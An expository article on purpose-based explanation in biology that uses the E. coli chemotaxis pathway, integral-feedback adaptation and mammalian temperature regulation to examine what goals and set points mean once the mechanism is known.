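# Goal-directed explanation in biology where the mechanism is known

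## Purpose words in biology

A teleological explanation accounts for a process or trait by the end it serves or tends towards. Examples are "the heart beats in order to circulate the blood" and "swallows fly south to escape the cold". Aristotle held that a developing animal has its goal within itself, Galen explained the organs of the body by what each contributes to the whole, and in 1616 William Harvey wrote that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the arteries. Darwin's theory of natural selection let biologists explain adaptation without a designer, but Darwin continued to write about "final causes", the old term for ends that explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026), the prevailing opinion is still that biology cannot do without such notions. It is less clear what these notions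 mean, and the question is most awkward where biologists already know how each part of the mechanism works.

One example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. If a cell meets a rising concentration of a nutrient and continues in a straight line, a biologist might write, "The cell kept going in order to reach the food." The same biologist could also describe the event in molecular terms, much as *Diverse domain architectures of CheA histidine kinase* (Berry, Andrianova and Zhulin, 2023) describes the pathway. The nutrient bound to receptors in the cell's membrane, which lowered the activity of an enzyme, CheA. CheA then transferred fewer phosphate groups to another protein, CheY. When CheY carries a phosphate group, it makes the flagellar motors turn clockwise and the cell tumble. Because less CheY carried phosphate, the motors kept turning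 counterclockwise and the cell swam on.

The purpose wording seems to add something to the molecular account, which mentions food only as molecules that have already reached the cell. The purpose wording refers to a place that the cell has not reached and may never reach. It suggests that the cell would have behaved differently had the food been elsewhere, and it makes sense of saying that the cell failed. But someone who had only the purpose sentence would probably guess the wrong mechanism, because "in order to reach" suggests steering, and *E. coli* does not steer. After each tumble it sets off in a random direction, and only the length of the run depends on what it meets. Endres (2026) writes in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that bacteria "do not attempt to estimate the direction of the gradient".

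### Four questions in one "why"

Purpose words cause trouble partly because people use "why does it do that?" to ask how the thing works, what it is for, what state it tends towards, or how it came to exist.

Explaining how a system works means giving its mechanism: its parts, their activities and their arrangement, which together produce what the system does. In the heart, for example, muscle contracts in a fixed order and valves stop blood from flowing backward. Moss and Nicholson (2012), in *On nature and normativity*, distinguish this causal sense of "mechanism" from two others, a philosophical thesis about the nature of life and the workings of a machine-like structure. A biologist can therefore give the mechanism of chemotaxis (movement biased by a gradient in chemical concentration) without holding that a bacterium is a machine.

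A function is what a part or behaviour is for, as opposed to everything else it does. Noses support glasses, for example, but that is not their function. Biologists do not always use the word this way. *We simply cannot go on being so vague about 'function'* contrasts molecular biologists, who tend to be satisfied with "what it does", with evolutionary biologists, who also want "why it is there". The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith used the second sense when he wrote that the heart evolved because it pumped blood, meaning that animals with better pumps left more descendants. The article complains that publicity around ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, used conclusions about function in one sense to "refute" hypotheses about function in the other. Even this two-way split may be too coarse. *The meanings of 'function' in biology* examines 42 uses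 of the word and its derivatives in 20 abstracts about genes and proteins, and argues that the split hides assumptions biologists ought to state.

A goal is the end state towards which a process or behaviour tends, such as a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. Goal and function often coincide: attracting mates is both the function and the goal of a bird's courtship dance. But Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives reasons for distinguishing them. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, because they are a structure rather than an activity. A behaviour can have both, but they may differ. The philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 example is freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Wright argued that experiments with artificial light show that the goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while the function is to maintain their oxygen supply.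 Okasha thinks Wright has the biology wrong, since escape from predators is the likelier benefit, but he accepts the point. The plankton respond to light, but the benefit of responding may come from something that merely accompanies it.

Many of the processes that people describe as having goals depend on negative feedback, in which a deviation from some value produces a change that reduces the deviation. The usual example is a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room cools below the 20 degrees set on its dial. That temperature is the set point, the value to which a controller returns the variable it controls. Philosophers dispute whether a thermostat has a goal in whatever sense a salmon has one.

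Natural selection is a large part of the historical explanation for most traits of organisms. Biologists often phrase that explanation as if it were about motives. For example, they might say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha says this is false as a description of the bee, which "does not really want anything" because its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. But the sentence may well be true as shorthand for why egg-eating spread among the ancestors of present-day bees.

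Answering one of these questions can leave another open, as it does for bacterial chemotaxis. Keegstra, Carrara and Stocker (2022) write in *The ecological roles of bacterial chemotaxis* that "how bacterial chemotaxis is performed is much better understood than why." The usual answer to the "why" is foraging. But some of the earliest experiments showed *E. coli* swimming towards compounds that it does not take up, and certain amino acids of low nutritional value attract it more strongly than any sugar. Colin, Ni and colleagues (2021) favor the foraging explanation more in *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*. They count finding nutrients, and more generally good places to grow, among the major functions of chemotaxis, but they too say that its physiological importance is not well established even in the model species. Most of what biologists know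 about chemotaxis comes from the laboratory, so this uncertainty does not show that its function is beyond the reach of ordinary evidence. Keegstra and colleagues want more tracking of bacteria where they live, from guts to oceans.

### Backward causes and missing minds

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists four reasons for distrusting purpose words, taken from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr. Purpose words seem to posit a special life force, to require causes that work backwards in time, and to be incompatible with mechanistic explanation, and they attribute the action of a mind where there is none. On Mayr's list, the third problem follows from the first two. Since few people still defend life forces, the remaining worries are backward causation and the attribution of minds.

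The worry about time is that purpose words seem to explain an event by a later one. If we say that a salmon leaves the sea in order to reach the stream where it hatched, we seem to explain its departure by its arrival. But causes come before their effects, and the arrival comes after the departure. The arrival may also never happen. Okasha mentions the salmon whose stream has dried up. It sets out like any other, but its arrival can't have caused its departure because it never arrives.

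The usual replies to the objection about backward causation replace the future end with something in the present or past. When a person walks to the station to catch a train, the replacement is an intention, which exists before the walk begins. Mayr proposed an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, that is already in the organism when the process starts. Those who rely on feedback point to the present deviation from some value, and those who rely on natural selection point to earlier salmon that arrived and bred. In *E. coli*, no physical step runs backward in time. Colin and colleagues describe how chemical changes to the receptors give the cell a short-term memory, so that its motors respond to the difference between the concentration now and a moment ago. The objection therefore applies to reading "in order to reach the food" as the name of a cause, not to anything the cell does. Someone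 who gives up that reading still has to say which replacement, if any, should be called the goal, and different candidates may imply different goals.

The most familiar stand-in, an intention, raises the worry about minds. If ends explain what people do only because people have those ends in mind, then an organism without a mind has no ends, and talk of its purposes is at best a figure of speech. In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that having a goal cannot require an intention, because there are genuine goal-directed processes in organisms that cannot have intentions, such as a tadpole's development into a frog. His argument depends on the premise that these processes really are goal-directed, which he took as given. Okasha asks whether people might be projecting the goals.

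Explaining behaviour by its purpose can also discourage researchers from looking for the mechanism. *Portia* spiders will detour around an obstacle to reach prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. They first appear to scan the ground, as if planning a route. Okasha, drawing on Louise Barrett's work, reports that experiments found no planning and that the spider instead chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. A researcher content with "it wants to get round behind the prey" would have had little reason to look for that rule.

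### What it takes to know a mechanism

Biologists understand a mechanism well when they know its parts, their interactions and their rates well enough to predict what a change will do. Berry and colleagues describe an example in *E. coli*, where CheA includes a segment that binds CheY and speeds up the transfer of phosphate but isn't necessary for it. Deleting this segment makes the transfer much slower and the cell worse at chemotaxis. The cell can compensate for the loss if it is made to produce large amounts of the segment that carries the phosphate. Results like these show what each part contributes and what can substitute for it, which a list of parts would not.

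*E. coli* chemotaxis is about as well understood as anything in cell biology. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) calls the chemotaxis networks of *E. coli* and other swimming bacteria "arguably the most thoroughly studied" of known signalling pathways. Colin and colleagues say that mathematical models can capture a typical cell's behaviour in a simple gradient "down to minute quantitative details".

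Even so, the understanding is incomplete, especially outside the model species. When Berry and colleagues compared 13,673 CheA sequences from bacteria and archaea, only 46% had the same five-segment layout as the *E. coli* protein, and nearly 52% lacked the segment that binds CheY. Questions also remain about *E. coli* itself. Since 1977 the standard view, due to the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell, had been that the cell senses gradients about as well as physics allows. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, discusses new work by Henry Mattingly and colleagues, who estimate that only about 1% of the available information reaches the cell's internal signal. Their estimate puts in doubt how well the system performs, but it doesn't change the account of its parts and main causal links.

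### How often biologists write about goals

"Function" is everyday vocabulary in biology, but Okasha points out that "goal-directed" is not, so it is doubtful that biologists literally keep talking about goals when they know the mechanism. Okasha searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly articles, for "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in titles, abstracts and keywords from 1900 to 2021. Of the 14,105 results, 198 (about 1.4%) were in biology journals, while neuroscience and psychology accounted for the largest share. Researchers on animal cognition also often use the term more narrowly, for behaviour that stems from something like a belief and a desire. That would exclude an insect flying towards a light and presumably a bacterium.

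Okasha gives no matching count for "function", so the contrast between the words rests on his knowledge of the field, though few biologists would dispute it. A search for one adjective also misses sentences that attribute a goal in other words, which Nagel had already noted is possible. Such sentences are common in recent writing on chemotaxis. Colin and colleagues say that bacteria adapt their swimming "in order to swim towards their preferred environment". Berry and colleagues write that chemosensory systems enable fast "decision making", using quotation marks themselves, and then turn immediately to kinases and phosphate groups. The American Society for Microbiology's *Chemotaxis* (2026), an article for general readers, uses even looser language, in which bacteria "find their friends".

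These phrases do not all imply purpose equally strongly. The quotation marks around "decision making" look like a disclaimer, and nobody will take the friends literally. "Strategy" is harder to dismiss. It appears without quotation marks in research papers, sometimes in the title, as in *Discrete turn strategies emerge in information-limited navigation* (2026). It could be a technical term for a rule that fixes what the cell does in each situation, which would not imply a strategist, but it usually appears with other purpose words. Endres writes of "a strategy optimized for robustness rather than maximal information transmission", and nothing can be optimized without some measure of doing well.

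The question in the title of Endres's other article, whether *E. coli* is good at chemotaxis, has the same feature. The cell does badly if judged by how much of the available information it uses. In simulations by Mattingly and colleagues, an ideal cell that used all of the information also climbed the gradient a few times faster. Endres answers that in shallow gradients noise lengthens some runs and shortens others, so the errors cancel in the average climbing speed, and a cell can waste most of its information and still navigate well. The dispute is partly about physics, and experiments could narrow it. But it is also about which measure of success to apply to the cell, and the list of reactions inside the cell does not include one. A physicist may pick a measure because it is convenient, without supposing that it matters to the bacterium.

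## How Escherichia coli swims towards attractants

*E. coli* moves in runs and tumbles. During a run, its flagella wind together into a bundle that pushes the cell forward. When motors briefly reverse, the bundle falls apart and the cell tumbles. In experiments that Uri Alon and colleagues published in 1999, undisturbed cells tumbled 0.44 times per second. Barkai and Leibler simulated the swimming with a run speed of 20 micrometres per second in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (1997). At that speed and tumbling rate, a typical run would cover roughly 45 micrometres, some twenty times the length of the cell.

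The cell does not steer, so chemotaxis works entirely through the timing of tumbles. The cell tends to tumble later when the concentration of attractant has been rising and sooner when it has been falling. A small difference in timing is enough to move it up the gradient. A cell that could only swim straight up or straight down a gradient would drift upward at 1 micrometre per second, a twentieth of its swimming speed, if its upward runs lasted about 10% longer than its downward runs. In Barkai and Leibler's simulation, a cell drifted at about that speed when the share of its receptors with attractant bound to them changed by less than about 1% per second.

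The cell has to compare past and present concentrations over a short period, because water molecules continually jostle and turn a cell this small. At the rate of random turning that Barkai and Leibler assumed, a cell largely loses its heading within several seconds even if it never tumbles. The concentration a minute ago is therefore almost useless for determining whether the cell is now swimming towards the attractant.

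### From the receptors to the motor

The pathway begins at the receptors, proteins about 30 nanometres long that pass through the cell's inner membrane. Their outer ends bind attractants, and their inner ends hold the enzyme CheA and a coupling protein, CheW. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor. According to *Studying bacterial chemosensory array with CryoEM* (Qin and Zhang, 2021), the two most abundant are Tar, which responds to the amino acid aspartate and the sugar maltose, and Tsr, which responds to the amino acid serine.

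Receptors work in groups. The smallest assembly in which they can control CheA has six pairs of receptors, one pair of CheA molecules and two molecules of CheW. Thousands of these proteins lock together in a hexagonal lattice, the receptor array, usually near one end of the cell. Hadjidemetriou, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms of E. coli chemotaxis signaling pathways visualized using cryoET*, attribute much of the pathway's sensitivity to this lattice. Neighbouring units affect one another, so a small change in the number of occupied receptors can produce a larger change in CheA activity. Colin and colleagues add that the lattice contains different kinds of receptor, so the cell can combine the effects of several chemicals in a single output.

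Active CheA takes a phosphate from ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most of the cell's reactions, and passes it to CheY. Phosphorylated CheY diffuses to the flagellar motors and makes tumbles more likely. Attractant makes tumbles less likely because it switches receptors, and the CheA attached to them, into an inactive state.

Another enzyme, CheZ, removes the phosphate from CheY. As a result, the level of phosphorylated CheY drops in under a second once attractant binds, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The signal at the motor therefore closely reflects the current state of the receptors. Without CheZ, CheY that was phosphorylated before the attractant arrived would keep causing tumbles for some time afterwards.

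These steps explain why attractant suppresses tumbling, but they would not be enough for chemotaxis. With these steps alone, a cell in a solution rich in attractant would keep its CheA switched off and hardly ever tumble. A further rise or a modest fall in concentration could then make little difference to its swimming. But real cells remain sensitive across about five orders of magnitude of concentration (Mello and Tu, 2014, *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*).

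The slower part of the pathway makes this possible. Each receptor has several sites that can carry a methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens. CheR adds methyl groups and CheB removes them. Extra methyl groups make the receptor more likely to be active, so they can offset the effect of attractant. The process is slow partly because the cell has so little CheR. Barkai and Leibler's standard model cell has 10,000 receptor complexes but only 200 molecules of CheR, each of which takes about ten seconds to add one methyl group. At that rate, the cell takes more than eight minutes to add an average of one methyl group per receptor.

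### Why activity returns to the same level

In precise adaptation, a cell's signalling activity returns to its earlier level while the new stimulus persists. If someone adds aspartate to a dish of *E. coli*, the cells almost stop tumbling. Minutes later they tumble as often as before, although the aspartate is still there. The methyl groups must have cancelled the attractant's effect almost exactly, and they do so for both small and large doses.

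Earlier models could reproduce this only if their reaction rates were carefully matched, and a small change in the amount of one enzyme would have spoiled the match. Barkai and Leibler showed that no such matching is necessary if CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors while CheR adds them at a constant rate.

Let *m* be the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and *a* the fraction of receptors that are active. In simplified form, the scheme is:

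dm/dt = V_R − V_B·a

Here V_R is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, and V_B is the rate at which CheB would remove them if every receptor were active. Methylation stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens when *a* = V_R/V_B. The attractant concentration does not appear in the equation, so it cannot affect this final value. Attractant changes *a* immediately, but *m* then keeps changing until *a* returns to V_R/V_B.

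Suppose, for illustration, that V_R is 0.02 and V_B is 0.06 methyl groups per receptor per second, so that activity settles at 0.02/0.06, or one third. If attractant then lowers activity to 0.05, CheB has fewer active receptors to work on, and its rate of removal falls to 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003. CheR still adds methyl groups at 0.02. Methylation therefore rises by 0.017 methyl groups per receptor per second, or about one per receptor per minute.

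The recovery also depends on how strongly methylation affects activity. Suppose each additional methyl group raises *a* by 0.2. Activity then climbs from 0.05 to about 0.20 after one minute, 0.27 after two and 0.33 after five. The climb slows because CheB removes methyl groups faster as more receptors become active. At the end, the average receptor carries 1.4 more methyl groups than before, and the attractant is still present.

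If the experimenter washes the attractant away, the extra methyl groups raise activity to about 0.62. CheB then removes methyl groups faster than CheR adds them, and activity falls back to one third. In the simple equation, the two recoveries are mirror images, but in real cells, and in Barkai and Leibler's full model, the responses to adding and removing attractant differ markedly.

The result depends on CheB acting preferentially on active receptors. If CheB removed methyl groups from any methylated receptor, the equation would be dm/dt = V_R − V_B·m. Methylation would then settle at a fixed level regardless of the attractant concentration, and activity would stay at 0.05.

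Barkai and Leibler's version is a little more complicated, because CheB's rate levels off when many receptors are active. They write the removal term as V_B·A/(K_b + A), where A is the concentration of active receptors and K_b is the concentration at which CheB works at half its maximum speed. The steady level of A is then K_b·V_R/(V_B − V_R), which again does not depend on the attractant. When A is much smaller than K_b, removal is proportional to A, as in the worked example. V_R must be smaller than V_B, or CheR would keep adding methyl groups until the receptors had no free sites left.

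They also built a fuller model with nine rate constants and three protein concentrations, and randomly raised or lowered all of these by a factor of two. More than 80% of the altered model cells still came within about 15% of precise adaptation. Their adaptation times varied much more, and so did the activity level they returned to, because it depends on how much of each enzyme the cell has.

This fits an older observation that genetically identical bacteria differ in how often they tumble and how long they take to adapt, though each still adapts. Each cell has only a couple of hundred CheR molecules, so chance differences in their number could explain the variation. In the model, tumbling frequency and adaptation time also vary together, as experimenters had already seen in real cells.

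Mello and Tu point out that the scheme ignores the phosphorylation steps and assumes that CheR works at full speed, an assumption they consider questionable. In their more complete model, perfect adaptation requires six conditions, some of them unlikely to hold exactly in a cell. But adaptation remains near-perfect when some of the conditions fail, and they argue that this tolerance explains the behaviour of real bacteria. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* likewise suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be very rare in living things and that coming close may be good enough.

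### Cells with the wrong amounts of protein

Researchers could test Barkai and Leibler's model by changing the amounts of the proteins in living cells. If adaptation depended on carefully matched rates, it should fail when a cell has several times the normal amount of one enzyme. If the model is right, the tumbling frequency and the adaptation time should change while adaptation stays precise.

Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, ran this test in 1999. To vary the amount of CheR, for example, they used bacteria that lacked its gene and supplied the gene on a small loop of DNA, where they could switch it on to different degrees. They added a saturating dose of aspartate and measured tumbling with a computer that tracked swimming cells on video, usually 100 to 400 per data point. They measured precision as the steady tumbling frequency of unstimulated cells divided by that of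 cells that had adapted to aspartate, so a value of 1 means exact adaptation.

Cells without any CheR did not tumble and could not adapt. As the team raised CheR from 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about one minute, and the tumbling frequency increased roughly threefold. Precision stayed at 1, within the error of the measurement. They obtained similar results when they changed other proteins:

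| Change to the cell | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times normal | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB at 12 times normal | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| CheB without the segment that receives phosphate | 0.74 | 9 | 0.90 ± 0.13 |
| No CheZ | 1.6 | 10 | 1.10 ± 0.14 |
| Six pathway proteins at about 5 times normal | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

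The tumbling frequency varies more than elevenfold in this table, while every value for precision is compatible with 1. The error margins are fairly wide, so the experiment could have missed a departure of 5 or 10% from 1 in some of the altered strains. The results are still strong evidence against the idea that the cell needs finely matched protein levels.

The changes also go in the direction the equation implies. More CheR raises V_R/V_B and with it the tumbling frequency, while more CheB lowers both. More CheR also shortens adaptation. After a saturating dose of attractant, almost no receptors are active, so CheB removes almost no methyl groups and methylation rises at a rate close to V_R. Doubling the amount of CheR therefore roughly halves the time this rise takes.

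Cells take ten minutes to adapt to a very large stimulus. *Rate thresholds in cell signaling have functional and phenotypic consequences* (Thiemicke and Neuert, 2023) describes early studies in which cells adapted within a few seconds. Stimulus size probably explains most of the difference, since adapting to a small increase in attractant requires far fewer extra methyl groups.

The feedback that produces precise adaptation seems to be CheB's preference for active receptors, as Barkai and Leibler proposed. Phosphorylation of CheB could also return activity to normal. CheA passes phosphate to CheB as well as to CheY, and phosphorylated CheB works faster, so more activity leads to faster removal of methyl groups, which reduces activity. Hadjidemetriou and colleagues still describe the reset in these terms. But the cells in the table's fourth row adapt even though their shortened CheB lacks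 the part that receives the phosphate, so phosphorylation of CheB may have a different role.

Precise adaptation also seems to matter for chemotaxis. Mutants that lack both CheR and CheB tumble about as often as normal cells, but they adapt only partially and climb gradients very poorly. Cells with an abnormal tumbling frequency but normal adaptation climb about as well as normal cells. Alon and colleagues nonetheless allowed that exact adaptation might be a side effect of another property that natural selection favoured, such as amplifying weak signals.

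### Integral feedback

Engineers had long used the same arrangement to hold machines at a chosen value. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that the Barkai–Leibler model contains integral feedback, which is negative feedback in which the correction grows with the error summed over time. Rewriting the equation makes this visible:

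dm/dt = V_B·(V_R/V_B − a)

The expression in brackets is the error, the gap between the set point V_R/V_B and the current activity. Methylation changes at a rate proportional to this error, so the methylation level at any time reflects the sum of all the errors so far. Once the error reaches zero, the sum stops changing, so in the worked example the 1.4 extra methyl groups stay on the receptors and keep offsetting the attractant.

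Other kinds of feedback cannot do this. A controller can respond to the size of an error, to its accumulated total or to how fast it is changing (Quanta Magazine, 2019). The attractant in the example lowers activity by 0.283. A controller that responds only to size, with a correction four times as large as the remaining error, would bring activity most of the way back. It would have to leave an error of about 0.057, because with no error there would be no correction and the attractant would lower activity again. A controller that responds only to the rate of change stops correcting as soon as activity stops changing, even at the wrong value.

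Yi and colleagues went further and argued that any robust way of achieving perfect adaptation must include integral feedback in some form. John Doyle, one of the team, told Quanta Magazine that the proof "is an old theorem in control theory." The argument applies only to systems that adapt perfectly without careful tuning, and no measurement can distinguish perfect adaptation from a sufficiently good approximation. Molecules other than methyl groups could also hold the accumulated total. The argument gives a reason to look for something that holds such a total wherever a living system keeps returning to the same value despite large changes in its parts.

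In the Barkai–Leibler scheme, the methyl groups hold the accumulated error, meaning the accumulated difference between the cell's current tumbling tendency and a set point. The set point is the ratio of two rates. It isn't held by any molecule, and it changes whenever the cell makes more CheR or CheB. *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) also describes bacteria as integrating this difference, but it describes the set point as "stored internally as methyl groups".

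### Two feedback loops

The internal loop, from receptor activity to methylation and back, works just as well in a uniform solution, where there is no gradient to climb. Alon and colleagues' cells returned to their usual tumbling frequency in evenly mixed aspartate, but this did not carry them in any particular direction.

The cell moves up the gradient because of a second loop, which passes through the environment. Receptor activity affects when the cell tumbles, tumbling affects where it goes, and its position determines how much attractant reaches the receptors. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) call this behavioural feedback in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

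The two loops oppose each other. Rising attractant lowers activity and so delays tumbling, while methylation counteracts that change. Chemotaxis is possible because methylation takes time to do this. Suppose an experimenter raises the concentration steadily, so that the attractant alone would lower activity by 0.001 per second. With the rates used earlier, methylation raises activity by 0.012 times the error per second. The two effects balance when the error is 0.001/0.012, or about 0.083, which holds activity at 0.25 instead of one third for as long as the rise continues. Integral feedback removes the error that a constant stimulus causes, but some error remains while the stimulus keeps growing.

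A swimming cell does not experience such a steady rise, because it changes direction every couple of seconds, but methylation still lags behind. During an upward run, attractant lowers activity before methylation can catch up, so the run tends to last longer. If methylation were almost instantaneous, activity would hardly move from its set point and the cell would swim at random. If it were extremely slow, activity would depend partly on concentrations the cell met long ago. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the result as a differentiator combined with a filter. The output follows how fast the concentration changes, while the filter smooths out rapid random fluctuations. The amount of smoothing depends on the activity of CheR and CheB.

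The loop through the environment has no set point for the concentration of attractant, so a cell does not stop at a particular concentration. Near a peak, most directions lead to lower concentrations, so runs away from the peak tend to end early and cells gather around it. Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between suppressing tumbling rapidly, which helps a cell climb, and adapting precisely, which helps it stay near the peak. The speed of the climb depends on the shape of the gradient, because *E. coli* responds to relative changes in concentration. Cells drift at a constant speed up an exponential gradient, slow down as they climb a linear one, and speed up as they approach a point source.

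Either loop can fail while much of the other stays intact. The mutants without CheR and CheB lack the internal loop but still swim, tumble and respond to attractant. Flowing water can disrupt the other loop. Colin and colleagues report that shear, which arises where neighbouring layers of water move at different speeds, turns swimming bacteria and makes chemotaxis less effective even when it leaves the gradient unchanged. The cell's proteins may be working normally, but its tumbles have less influence on where it goes. Even with a full description of the proteins, one could not predict whether the cell reaches the attractant without knowing how its movements change what it meets next.

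### Open questions about the pathway

Nobody seriously disputes the order of the main steps. The remaining questions are mostly about how particular steps work, and several concern the receptor array. Researchers have imaged the array by freezing cells and photographing them from many angles with an electron microscope. In 2022, Hadjidemetriou and colleagues wrote that the resolution for arrays within a membrane was mostly 1.5 to 3 nanometres, too coarse to place individual atoms, and described using computer simulations to fill in the detail. In 2021, Qin and Zhang wanted a series of near-atomic images showing the array as it responds to an attractant and then adapts, but no such series existed yet.

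The layout of the array is also partly unexplained. In miniature *E. coli* cells, which bud off from certain mutants, microscopists have found a second arrangement in which CheA forms straight stripes. Hadjidemetriou and colleagues suggest that membrane curvature or the relative amounts of the proteins might determine which arrangement forms, and that the two arrangements might amplify signals to different degrees. Another long-standing question is why arrays gather near the ends of the cell.

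It is unclear whether attractant has to increase at some minimum rate before the motor, at the end of the pathway, responds. Thiemicke and Neuert compare two sets of experiments that used gradually changing concentrations. In one, researchers attached fluorescent tags to CheY and CheZ and found that the signal inside the cell changed even when the concentration rose very slowly. In the other, researchers measured the rotation of the flagella and found signs that it did not change unless the concentration rose at a minimum rate. The motor might respond only after phosphorylated CheY changes by a certain amount, or the apparent minimum might reflect the time the cell takes to register a change. Thiemicke and Neuert propose measuring the internal signal and the tumbling under the same gradients.

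Adaptation to serine is also puzzling, because in some circumstances cells in serine settle at a lower tumbling frequency than before. Mello and Tu think the failure of one or more of their six conditions could explain such cases. In 2026, researchers were still working out why so little of the information available in a gradient reaches the signal inside the cell.

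## Homeostasis, controllers and set points

Bacteria hold their tumbling frequency steady, and mammals do the same for many more things, including body temperature and blood calcium. The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in the nineteenth century that an animal's cells live in an internal environment of blood and other fluids, and that the constancy of this environment lets the animal live freely in a changing world. He wrote that all the vital mechanisms have only one object, to keep the conditions of life in the internal environment constant. In 1929 the American physiologist Walter Cannon set out his own version of the idea and called it homeostasis, meaning a condition that may vary but stays relatively constant. He quoted Bernard's sentence in his 1932 book *The Wisdom of the Body*.

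Bernard's "object" is openly teleological, and Cannon's title suggests that the body has good judgement. Yet *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, points out that the word "purpose" does not appear in the index of Cannon's book. Later physiologists attached numbers to the purposes. People now say the human body aims at 37 °C, which sounds more definite than saying a bacterium aims at food. But whether anything in the body corresponds to that number depends on how the regulation works.

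### Proportional and integral control

Suppose that an incubator should stay at 37 °C. In a cold room it would settle at 34 °C if its heater kept running at the usual rate, so the disturbance, *d*, is 3 degrees. A proportional controller adds heat in proportion to the error that remains. If each degree of error brings in enough extra heat to warm the incubator by *K* degrees, the error that remains is *d* minus *K* times itself, which gives:

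error = d/(1 + K)

With a gain *K* of 9, the error is 0.3 degrees and the incubator settles at 36.7 °C. A gain of 29 would cut the error to 0.1 degrees, but no finite gain removes it.

Now suppose the incubator has an integral controller like the one in *E. coli*, and the correction grows each minute by a tenth of the current error. If we ignore the time the incubator takes to warm up, the error shrinks from 3 degrees to 1.1 after ten minutes, 0.4 after twenty and less than 0.01 after an hour. The correction ends up at 3 degrees and stays there.

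An observer could learn the integral controller's set point by moving the incubator from room to room, since it would return to 37 °C in each. Under proportional control, the incubator would settle at 36.7 °C in the cold room and, if the controller could also cool, at 37.3 °C in a room as far above 37 °C as the cold room is below it. It would settle at 37 °C only in a room where it needed neither heating nor cooling.

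A proportional controller also need not have a part that corresponds to 37. One engineer could build it with a dial set to 37 and a circuit that subtracts the actual temperature, *T*, from the dial setting, giving extra heating of 9 × (37 − T). Another could use a constant source of heat and a part that weakens it as the temperature rises, so that the heating is 333 − 9T. The two expressions are equal, so both incubators would settle at 36.7 °C in the cold room. Physiologists therefore have to examine the mechanism, as well as measure the temperature, to find out whether a body compares its temperature with a stored value.

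### Body temperature

According to Mitchell, Maloney and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Concepts of Thermal Physiology*, mammals regulate their temperature by proportional control, with some help from sensors that respond to the rate of change. They find no evidence of integral control in any animal. In their example, an animal in the heat starts panting at a threshold temperature, which they call the set point for panting, and pants harder as its temperature climbs further. Its temperature stops rising at a higher level, the operating point, where panting removes heat as fast as the animal gains it. If the animal cooled all the way back to the threshold, it would stop panting even though it was still in the heat.

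Core temperature has a lasting error during aerobic exercise. It rises to a level that depends on how hard the body is working and stays up for as long as the exercise continues. An integral controller with enough cooling power would bring it back down.

Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, rejected the idea that the body has a single temperature controller. In his account, each response, such as shivering, sweating or widening of the skin's blood vessels, has its own nerve pathway, and a different combination of skin and core temperatures triggers each one. No part of the brain has to compute an average temperature and compare it with a reference. The responses still look coordinated because each one changes the body's temperature, which moves the body closer to or further from the thresholds of the others.

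Suppose an animal shivers below 36.5 °C and sweats above 37.2 °C, each with a gain of 9. Cold that would otherwise lower its temperature to 34 °C lowers it only to about 36.3 °C, and heat that would otherwise raise it to 39 °C raises it only to about 37.4 °C. Its temperature stays close to 37 °C in both cases, although neither response has a threshold at 37 °C or depends on that number in any other way.

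Romanovsky's best evidence is that the thresholds for producing and losing heat can move separately. In shock caused by bacterial toxins, the brain temperature at which an animal starts producing extra heat falls by 2 °C, while the temperature at which it widens the blood vessels of its tail to lose heat falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. Critics replied that the animal needs to keep those vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it cannot use them for cooling. Romanovsky answered that this may well explain why the thresholds move separately, but that their separate movement is still hard to reconcile with a single controller.

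He also distinguished three ways in which physiologists use "set point". Some mean a reference signal inside a unified controller, which he thinks does not exist. Some mean the threshold of an individual response, which he considers legitimate but confusing. Others mean the temperature at which the body is regulated. He proposed calling this the "balance point", so that people would not look for a place in the brain where the set point is stored.

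Mitchell and colleagues also describe a separate threshold for each response, but they disagree with Romanovsky about which temperature the body regulates. Romanovsky says it is the deep body temperature, with signals from the skin serving as advance warnings, while Mitchell and colleagues say it is a combined temperature that includes the skin. The difference affects how to interpret an experiment in which armadillos' core temperature rose when they were exposed to cold. Some researchers took this as a failure of negative feedback. Mitchell and colleagues consider it entirely compatible with feedback, because cold skin lowers the combined temperature and the body responds by producing more heat, even if this makes the core warmer. They therefore think it is a mistake to judge how well an armadillo regulates its temperature by its core temperature alone.

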